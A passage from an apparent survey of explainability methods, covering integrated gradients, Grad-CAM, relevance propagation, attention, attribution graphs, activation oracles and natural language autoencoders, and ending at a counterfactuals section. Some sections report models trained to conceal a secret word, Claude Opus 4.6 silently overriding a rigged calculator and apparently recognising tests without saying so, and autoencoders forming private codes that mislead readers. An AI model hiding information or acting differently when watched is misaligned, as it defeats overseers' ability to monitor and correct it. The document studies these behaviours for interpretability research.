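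For a real network, software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. Completeness provides a check on the approximation. With ten points, their sum gives −10, −15.5 and −15.5 for the loan, which total −41 instead of −40. More points would shrink the difference, but they don't help when the model's output jumps. If the explainer uses the loan decision (1 or 0) instead of the score, the slope is zero everywhere except at the cut-off, where it doesn't exist. Integrated gradients then gives every feature zero, whereas the Shapley values were −⅓ each.

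### When integrated gradients and Shapley values differ

The loan values match the Shapley values because of how the formula combines debt and the flag. Only the 10 points that need both could be divided differently, and they come from the increase in debt multiplied by the increase in the flag. Both factors grow in proportion along the straight path, so each receives half of those points, as it does under Shapley's rule.

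Integrated gradients divides the credit for a product unequally if one factor has a higher power. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that, for products of features measured from the reference, each feature's share is proportional to its exponent. For *x*₁¹⁰⁰ × *x*₂, integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the credit to *x*₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature half.

A small change to the loan formula has the same effect. Suppose the bank replaces the late-payment deduction, flag × debt, with flag × [10 + (debt − 10)² / 10]. The deduction is unchanged for debts of 10 and 20, so all eight combinations in the Shapley calculation keep their scores and the Shapley values stay at −10, −15 and −15. Integrated gradients gives −10, −16.7 and −13.3, because the squared term gives debt two thirds of the shared 10 points. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022)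 points out that Shapley values computed against a single reference depend only on the corners of the box between the two inputs. Integrated gradients depends on the slopes along the box's diagonal.

The choice between these results is partly a matter of taste. *Distributing Synergy Functions* calls the unequal division "much more equitable", but Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference "somewhat subjective" for the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the smaller of two numbers. At the input (1, 3) with a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, which is the smaller number at every point along the path, and Shapley's rule gives each number half. Another consideration for the loan applicant is that the diagonal passes through impossible applicants with half a late-payment flag, while every corner is at least a possible application.

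They also argued that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later papers had produced counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply four sets of axioms that do single out the method. The formula itself is older, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) identifies its counterpart in economics as the Aumann–Shapley method of sharing costs.

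None of these results determines which reference to use. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for photographs and, for text, replacing each word's numerical representation with zeros. But black works badly for some pictures, because a pixel that is already black doesn't differ from the reference. Its attribution is zero even if it belongs to the black cat that the network recognised. The method can still expose faults in a network. In one that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture.

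### Grad-CAM: a heatmap from one layer

Scores for single pixels often look like scattered dots. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, produces a smoother heatmap by stopping the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which process images with small filters. Each filter scans the image for one pattern and produces a feature map, a grid of how strongly the pattern occurs at each position. Deeper layers respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still record roughly where they are.

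Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually take the last convolutional layer. To explain the class "cat", the software first computes the slope of the cat score with respect to every cell of every feature map *A*ᵏ. It averages the slopes over each map's *Z* cells to get one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

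heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ *A*ᵏ)

Here *y* is the class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Suppose a network has two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.25. A cell with activations of 4 and 2 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, and one with activations of 0 and 4 gets −1, which is set to 0. In the original study's networks, the result was a 14 by 14 grid, which the software stretches over the photograph and colours in.

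The heatmap shows roughly where the network found patterns that favour the chosen class. Its values don't add up to the score, and setting negative totals to zero removes evidence against the class. A clear heatmap for a class doesn't mean that the network predicted that class. In one experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" still highlighted the animals. The researchers present this as robustness, but someone who saw only the cat heatmap couldn't tell that the network had given "cat" almost no probability.

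The Grad-CAM paper's main evidence of faithfulness is a comparison with occlusion on 2,510 images. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254, against 0.168 to 0.220 for three older methods. This is an improvement, but Grad-CAM and occlusion still disagree a lot about which regions matter.

Grad-CAM has been more convincing as a way of finding faults. Selvaraju's team trained a network on pictures from an image search to distinguish doctors from nurses. It was only 82% accurate on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training pictures 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%.

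### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the output itself instead of measuring slopes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output unit a relevance equal to the prediction. Each unit then hands its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

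*R*ᵢ←ₖ = *R*ₖ × *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ / Σₕ *a*ₕ*w*ₕₖ

In this formula, *a*ᵢ is the activation of unit *i* in the lower layer, *w*ᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to unit *k*, and *R*ₖ is the relevance of unit *k*. If two units contributed 6 and −2 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive relevances of 12 and −4. The relevance of a unit that feeds several others is the sum of what it receives from each. Total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer (the conservation rule), so the relevances of the pixels sum to the prediction.

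Dividing relevance in proportion to each unit's contribution becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.9, a relevance of 4 is split into 200 and −196. A common fix, the ε-rule, adds a small number, ε, to the denominator. If ε is 0.9, the two units get 20 and −19.6, but these add up to only 0.4, so most of the original relevance is lost. In practice, ε is much smaller, so less relevance is lost.

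Conservation doesn't determine how much relevance each input gets. Bach and colleagues define layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as a set of constraints that many procedures can satisfy, and show that some of these procedures make no sense. For example, one gives every input a score with the same sign as the prediction, even inputs that count against it. A user therefore has to know which rule the software applies in each kind of layer.

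In the loan formula, the score of 40 is a constant 50, plus 30 for income, minus 20 for debt and minus 20 for flag × debt. If LRP's rule for products splits relevance evenly, debt and the flag each get −10 from the last term. LRP then assigns 30 to income, −30 to debt and −10 to late payments, and leaves 50 on the constant. Integrated gradients gave income −10, and both results are correct because the comparisons differ. LRP divides the applicant's own score, which here amounts to a comparison with someone who has no income, no debt and no late payments, whereas integrated gradients divided the score gap to an applicant who earns more.

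Each of these methods needs more access than LIME or SHAP, and their heatmaps make different claims even when they look alike:

| Method | Access needed | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Slopes at the input | A small change here would change the output strongly |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes at many points, and a reference input | This feature accounts for much of the difference from the reference |
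| Grad-CAM | Activations and slopes in one convolutional layer | Patterns in this area favour the chosen class |
| LRP | Activations and weights in every layer, and a rule for each type of layer | The chosen rules assign much of the output to this feature |

LRP also assigns a relevance score to every unit inside the network, but it doesn't show what those units represent. Researchers use other tools to find that out, such as attribution graphs.

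### The dispute over attention weights

Many networks that process text contain an attention mechanism, which gives each token (a word or part of a word) a weight and uses the weights to average the tokens' internal representations. Because the weights are never negative and add up to 1, they look like attributions, and researchers often displayed them as such.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks, which process a text one word after another. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, the weights had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of deleting single words. In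 a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. They suspect that recurrent layers mix information from the whole text into each position, so the weight on a position no longer refers only to the word there.

To test whether changing a network's attention weights would change its prediction, researchers shuffled those weights while holding the rest of the network fixed. They also searched for weights as different as possible that left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative review, the network put much of its attention on "waste", but alternative weights that emphasised "was" produced the same output of 0.01. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as when a network recognised diabetes in a hospital record, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

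Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accept the correlation results but object to the search for alternative attention weights, because Jain and Wallace inserted separate weights for every text without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

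Their own experiments first tested whether the networks needed attention at all. On two news datasets, fixing all attention weights at the same value hardly reduced performance (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them, out of a maximum of 1), so shuffling the weights there proves little. They then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. These networks predicted as well as the originals, and their attention weights diverged widely from the original ones, though less than in Jain and Wallace's search.

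Finally, they used the weights to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an imitating network. The order was the same on a dataset of short review sentences. On diabetes records, the imitating network's weights again did much worse than the originals, but better than equal weights. On a dataset about anaemia, they did as well as the originals.

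The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that very different attention weights can go with nearly the same predictions, so a display of attention can't establish that the highlighted words caused a network's decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter add good evidence that trained weights aren't arbitrary, but their last test shows that the weights help another network, not that the first one relied on those words. Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and word deletion don't provide the true explanation either. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for input words should prefer attention to methods designed to produce them. Neither side's experiments give a reason.

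### Relevance methods for transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, stack many attention layers, with other computations between them. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a token can receive high attention without being important for the result. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all the layers, doesn't solve this because it ignores the other computations.

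LRP can include them, but it needs a rule for the step that multiplies attention weights by the tokens' content. The product of flag and debt in the loan formula poses the same problem. One variant, CP-LRP, treats the weight as a constant and passes all relevance to the content. With the flag as the weight, debt would get −40 and late payments nothing. Another variant, AttnLRP, splits the relevance evenly, which would give debt −30 and late payments −10. It then traces the weight's half back to whatever determined the weight.

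*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting relevance evenly can give different scores depending on how a programmer groups the multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, computing 2 × 3 first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while computing 3 × 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients from a reference of zero gives 8 each in both cases, because slopes depend only on the function. In two small attention networks that computed the same function with different groupings, AttnLRP's scores for one had a correlation of only 0.79 with its scores for the other.

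They also compared several explainers with the effect of masking one token at a time in BERT, an early transformer:

| Correlation with single-token masking | Short review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

The low figures for integrated gradients show that a method can satisfy attractive axioms and still give results that differ from those of a direct intervention. But masking single tokens is an imperfect standard, since it can miss the importance of words that can stand in for each other. When You and colleagues instead removed tokens cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on the short sentences and slightly worse on the full reviews. The results favour relevance methods over attention rollout more clearly than they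 favour AttnLRP or CP-LRP over the other.

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) evaluate explanations without removing anything. They ask the contrastive question of why a model prefers one form of a verb to the other, such as singular to plural, and check how much relevance falls on the verb's subject. The subject should receive the relevance because it determines the correct form grammatically, although a model could choose that form for some other reason.

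Arras's team also showed how to compute both LRP variants as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which is simpler and faster than replacing the backward calculation in every layer. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies this shortcut to forecasting models and averages the absolute scores over many cases, which turns local explanations into a global one. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, which works on the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients. DynamicLRP needs full access to the network, and "model-agnostic" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the choice of architecture. Relevance scores can also be used to influence a model's answer as it is produced. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes them with AttnLRP's rules while a model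 that handles both images and text is answering, to reduce made-up content.

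## Can a language model's internal activity explain a single answer?

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token is a separate prediction based on the question and the answer so far. For each prediction, an explainer such as AttnLRP can score all the earlier tokens. A 100-token question with a 400-token answer produces about 120,000 scores, too many for anyone to read as an explanation of why the model gave that answer.

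Even the attribution scores for a single token can explain very little. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model continues with "Sally". A word-level attribution correctly points to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model matched the second "Aunt" to the first and copied the word that followed it. Word-level attribution also can't show steps that involve concepts missing from the text. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, a model may first have to represent Texas, which the question doesn't mention.

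### Learned features

Researchers look for these intermediate steps in the activations. Single units are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units. A learned feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed combination of units. People can often label it with a concept. In a layer with two units, a feature's direction might be (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (3, 4) has a strength of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 in that direction, and an activation of (4, −3) has a strength of 0. Learned features differ from the features in the loan example, which are parts of the input.

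One way to find such directions is with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of directions, with a penalty for using many of them at once. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this training does not reward directions for being meaningful to people. A person or another language model has to label them afterwards, usually by looking at the texts in which a direction is most active and naming what those texts have in common.

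Such a label describes what a feature responds to, but the network may make little use of that feature. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some learned features responded strongly to one name. Removing them weakened the model's preference for that name, but the model still chose correctly in 98% of prompts with fifteen of them removed at once. The most selective features also tended to have less effect than others.

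### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph links learned features to explain how a model produced one token. Each transformer layer contains attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that MLPs make these links hard to trace, because a learned feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A transcoder is a network that learns to imitate an MLP using only a few active features at a time. Ameisen's team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used transcoders to build attribution graphs.

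In Ameisen and colleagues' version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

*a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*E*(ℓ) *x*(ℓ))

*ŷ*(ℓ) = Σ *D*(*k*→ℓ) *a*(*k*), summed over the layers *k* ≤ ℓ

Here *x*(ℓ) is the model's activation at layer ℓ, *a*(ℓ) lists the strengths of the learned features, and *ŷ*(ℓ) approximates the MLP's output. *E* and *D* are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between *ŷ* and the real output, plus a penalty for active features.

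Explaining one token then takes six steps:

1. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model, a surrogate for the original.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the replacement's attention weights at the values that occur. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, add the difference as an "error node". On this prompt, the corrected replacement now gives exactly the original output.
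3. Compute the connections. With attention fixed, the effect of feature *s* on a later feature *t* is simply the strength of *s* multiplied by a weight, and the effects coming into *t* add up to its strength before the threshold.
4. Prune the graph by removing the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output. Typical settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%.
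5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. Change some of these features in the original model and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Fixing the attention weights leaves out part of the explanation, as the loan formula can illustrate. Holding the late-payment flag at 1, as in the LIME example, makes the formula easy to divide into parts, but the formula no longer shows why debt counts twice.

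### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of the published graphs shows the parallel paths that lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "calc: 36+59=" with 95. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths use rough sizes, with features for "about 30" and "about 59" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The paths meet in a feature for sums ending in 95, which produces the answer. Almost no features represent the full answer until the last layers.

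To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing the group for numbers ending in 6 suppressed the features for sums ending in 5 but left the size features mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. This fits the graph well, because the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit is what 9 + 9 would give. But reversing the group for numbers ending in 9 produced 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. The interventions are therefore better evidence for the division into paths than for the graph's ability to predict exact answers.

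Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on the Dallas question in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The graph contained a Texas feature between the question and the answer "Austin". When they suppressed it and put in a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best available standard for an explanation, because a wrong account of the feature's role would probably have failed the test.

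### How often the graphs work

Before the error correction in step 2, the largest replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest predictions, where the original's confidence was above 80%. The correction raises the match to 100% for the prompt in question by adding error nodes that nobody can interpret, and the two models may still reach the output in different ways. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

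Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a published example such as the addition graph is probably better than a typical result. The graphs fail when the important step is in the attention weights. For "Sally", the graph has the same gap as a word-level attribution. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on option B, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Lindsey and colleagues also tried a scrambled request for malicious software, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Anthropic has released open-source tools for making attribution graphs, so other researchers can look for more cases like these.

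*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) investigates why a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes ignored its tools. The researchers gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The researchers formed a hypothesis using a tool that describes activations in words, then checked it with an attribution graph. The graph showed that a feature for "ends in 91", already active while the model processed the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the calculator's output.

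### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by training a copy of the model that they want to study. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds an activation *v* from the studied model to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder:

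*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

The factor ‖*h*‖ / ‖*v*‖ scales *v* to the length of *h*. The oracle then writes its answer as usual. It learns from about a million examples with known answers, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and tasks where it predicts the words before or after an activation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on information that appears nowhere in the prompt. One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. Across three such secret-keeping tests, the oracle beat all the earlier activation-reading methods. On one of them, though, it did worse than a method that needs no internal access and makes the model continue a sentence such as "The secret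 is".

A question can mislead an oracle by suggesting what a plausible answer would look like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simpler method and found that rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%. When asked about a model's answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up, unrelated reason about memorable brand names.

### Natural language autoencoders

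A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without a question. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the one under study. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*, and the reconstructor turns *z* back into an activation without seeing the original. Training minimises the average squared error of the round trip:

L = E[ ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² ], with *z* drawn from AV(*h*)

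where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² ]

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned this average would get 0, and a perfect one would get 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

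L does not require *z* to be readable. Before the joint training, both parts therefore learn from summaries written by another Claude model. Each summary is a guess at what a language model would be processing at a given point in a text. During the joint training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries. Some early runs without this preparation produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

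The descriptions can still lead to discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. In another experiment, the model was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

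### Does good reconstruction mean a true explanation?

Suppose a network scores the loans and one of its units holds the late-payment deduction, flag × debt, which is 20 for the declined applicant. A verbaliser might write, "This value is 20, and it is a bonus for loyal customers." The reconstructor can return exactly 20 from the number alone, so the reconstruction is perfect, even though the formula subtracts the 20 and has no loyalty bonus. An intervention that sets the unit to 0 reveals the mistake, because the score rises from 40 to 60, whereas removing a bonus of 20 would lower it to 20.

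Šekrst and Geld argue against treating reconstruction as a test of truth, because a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. In their example, a state is described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". Mentioning those words may be enough to identify the activation. The claim about softening bad news gets credit only if it brings the reconstruction closer to the activation, and a false claim with similar wording could do that equally well.

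Editing the descriptions changed the model's behaviour, as with "rabbit" and "mouse", so one objection is that the words must have captured something real. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words pick out states with causal effects. But the evidence for this was the change in the model's output, not the reconstruction score, and they propose routinely running the same kind of test on a sample of descriptions.

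Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves mathematically a related point, that no reconstruction score, however high, can certify what a reader will learn from the text. For example, a verbaliser could write "income" for debt and "debt" for income, and a reconstructor could swap the two words back before reading. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person who took the text literally would get both wrong.

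Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They advise readers to look for recurring themes and check them by other means, as they did in their case studies. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less careful and describes activations as numbers that "encode Claude's thoughts". Šekrst and Geld's strongest criticism is that independent checks are hardest to find where people most want the tool. For example, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it. The rate of such descriptions exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never expressed the suspicion in its own text. The rate also fell when the researchers made prompts more realistic. But it would also fall if the descriptions reflected a state that only registers artificial-looking prompts,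 so the experiments don't establish that the model believed it was in a test.

### False claims and private codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the input text "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. The descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Denamganaï cites another evaluation, in which nearly every description contained at least one claim that the surrounding text contradicted. These findings cover only claims that a reader can check against the text, and claims about the model's reasoning could be less accurate.

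In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much the score depends on individual claims. He took an openly available autoencoder for the model Qwen2.5-7B, changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, and reran the reconstructor. The change made a detectable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The other 98% weren't necessarily false. The test is also insensitive and probably undercounts, since a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the result shows that a good score mostly reflects the gist of a text and provides almost no check on its details.

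Dingeto also found what he calls private codes, where the reconstructor relies on false wording. He built two small artificial settings, a story and a marketplace, where he knew the exact content of every activation. Codes appeared in all five standard training runs. When he switched to a reconstructor that had never seen the verbaliser's texts, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. This suggests that the false wording was useful mainly to the reconstructor that had trained with it.

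The evidence for private codes in full-sized autoencoders is weaker. Fraser-Taliente's team paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. It would have got much worse if a code depended on exact wording, but a code made of consistently misused concepts could survive a paraphrase. Denamganaï, who also compared original and independent reconstructors, found signs of a private convention in an autoencoder for Gemma-3-12B but not in one for Qwen2.5-7B.

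His main experiment tested how much the descriptions help a reader. Another language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set that also contained fluent false versions with one or two altered claims. On a scale where 0% means the evidence didn't help and 100% means a perfect ranking, descriptions of the activation scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. Reading the conversation itself scored 92% to 100%. An activation oracle's answers did little better than the descriptions, at 19%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, which is closer to what training rewards.

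### Improving the training

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests the tool on tasks that resemble an investigator's work, using Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. In one test, the model had to determine a blog author's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period of a book. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the document. The descriptions brought out information that the model contained but that didn't appear in its direct answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone, so the advantage may be smaller for stronger models.

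They then gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, together with a summary of the activations at earlier positions. After the usual 500 training steps, they added 50 steps in which another language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the verbaliser mostly avoided errors by becoming vague. One passage was about a Korean-language event and mentioned Cornell gift cards. The ordinary version named the wrong universities, and the version trained with the reward throughout mentioned only an "academic event".

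Their results also give direct evidence that reconstruction can improve while descriptions become less useful. All test scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions got worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind answers to maths problems. One variant, which received activations from 12 neighbouring positions, copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 3 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, so a verbaliser could earn much of its reward by quoting.

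The most relevant test for explaining a single answer is whether the descriptions can show that a misleading hint caused a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and used the descriptions to separate mistakes that depended on the mark from those the model made anyway. Neither longer training nor their changes to the method improved the results. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint. Denamganaï, however, found that activations in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B did contain information about whether a hint had caused the answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations directly, could detect this, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint.

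## What do counterfactuals, rules and training examples add?

An attribution of −10 for income and −15 each for debt and late payments doesn't tell the declined applicant how to get the loan. A counterfactual can. It is a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different answer, and the loan example has three simple ones:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Cut debt from 20 to 15 | 50 + 30 − 15 − 15 = 50 |
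| Raise income from 30 to 40 | 50 + 40 − 20 − 20 = 50 |
| Clear the late-payment flag | 50 + 30 − 20 − 0 = 60 |

Debt and late payments have equal attributions, but the amount each must change to alter the prediction is quite different. Paying off a quarter of the debt is enough, whereas the late-payment flag has to be removed entirely. Raising income is also enough to change the prediction, even though income has the smallest attribution.

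### The nearest approved applicant

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the search for a counterfactual *x*′ as an optimisation problem:

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalises missing the target output *y*′ (50 here), and the second penalises distance from the original case *x*. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. The search is much like training a model, except that it changes the input and keeps the parameters fixed.

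The result depends on the distance *d*. Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature *k* typically varies between people. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squares, tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short. Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 4 for debt. Raising income by 10 then has a distance of 1 and cutting debt by 5 has a distance of 1.25, so the applicant hears about income. If the software simply counts thousands, the debt change is nearer. The formula also needs a fix for the late-payment flag if fewer than half of all applicants have one, because the flag's MAD is then 0.

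The choice of distance can drastically change the result. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search tended to change the earlier grades, which have a narrow range, and returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the MAD-weighted distance, it changed the exam score instead of the grades.

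The search also treated race as a continuous number, although the data coded it as 0 or 1, and returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. In the loan example, it could return a flag of 0.5, which gives a score of exactly 50. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then kept the closer result. For both black students in their example, the counterfactual then included being white. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the model's prediction depended on race.

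### Many counterfactuals, and the trouble with advice

The formula approves any late payer whose income is at least twice their debt, so the applicant could also get the loan with an income of 34 and a debt of 17, or with many other combinations. A neural network's boundary between approval and refusal also has many nearby points, and searches from different random starting values can end at different ones. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering people several of these counterfactuals. Günther and colleagues point out that the search methods used in practice are heuristic, so the counterfactual they return may not be the nearest.

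A change that is small in the data may be impossible for the person. The applicant can't undo a late payment, although they can dispute a wrong entry, and nobody can become younger. Software can hold such features fixed, but it has no information on whether this applicant would find it easier to earn another 10 thousand or to pay off 5 thousand.

Even a feasible change can have side effects. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays 10 more, but has to borrow 6 for a car to get there. Their income is now 40 and their debt 26, so their score falls from 40 to 38. The counterfactual was correct about the formula, but it held debt fixed. Side effects can also help. A raise of 5 that lets the applicant pay off 3 of the debt brings the score to 51, although neither change would be enough alone.

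Wachter and colleagues concede that their method treats features as independent, but argue that this is reasonable for finding errors in a person's data and that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to check a record, but a weaker defence of using them as advice. Karimi and other researchers therefore look for actions rather than changed inputs when they study recourse, meaning ways for people to change their situation and get a different decision. They use a causal model to work out what else each action would change.

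König and colleagues add that an action can improve the prediction without improving what the model is trying to predict. In one of Wachter and colleagues' examples, a diabetes model would give a woman a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. A treatment that changed only her insulin level would change the score, but not necessarily her risk of diabetes.

### Anchors: facts that were enough

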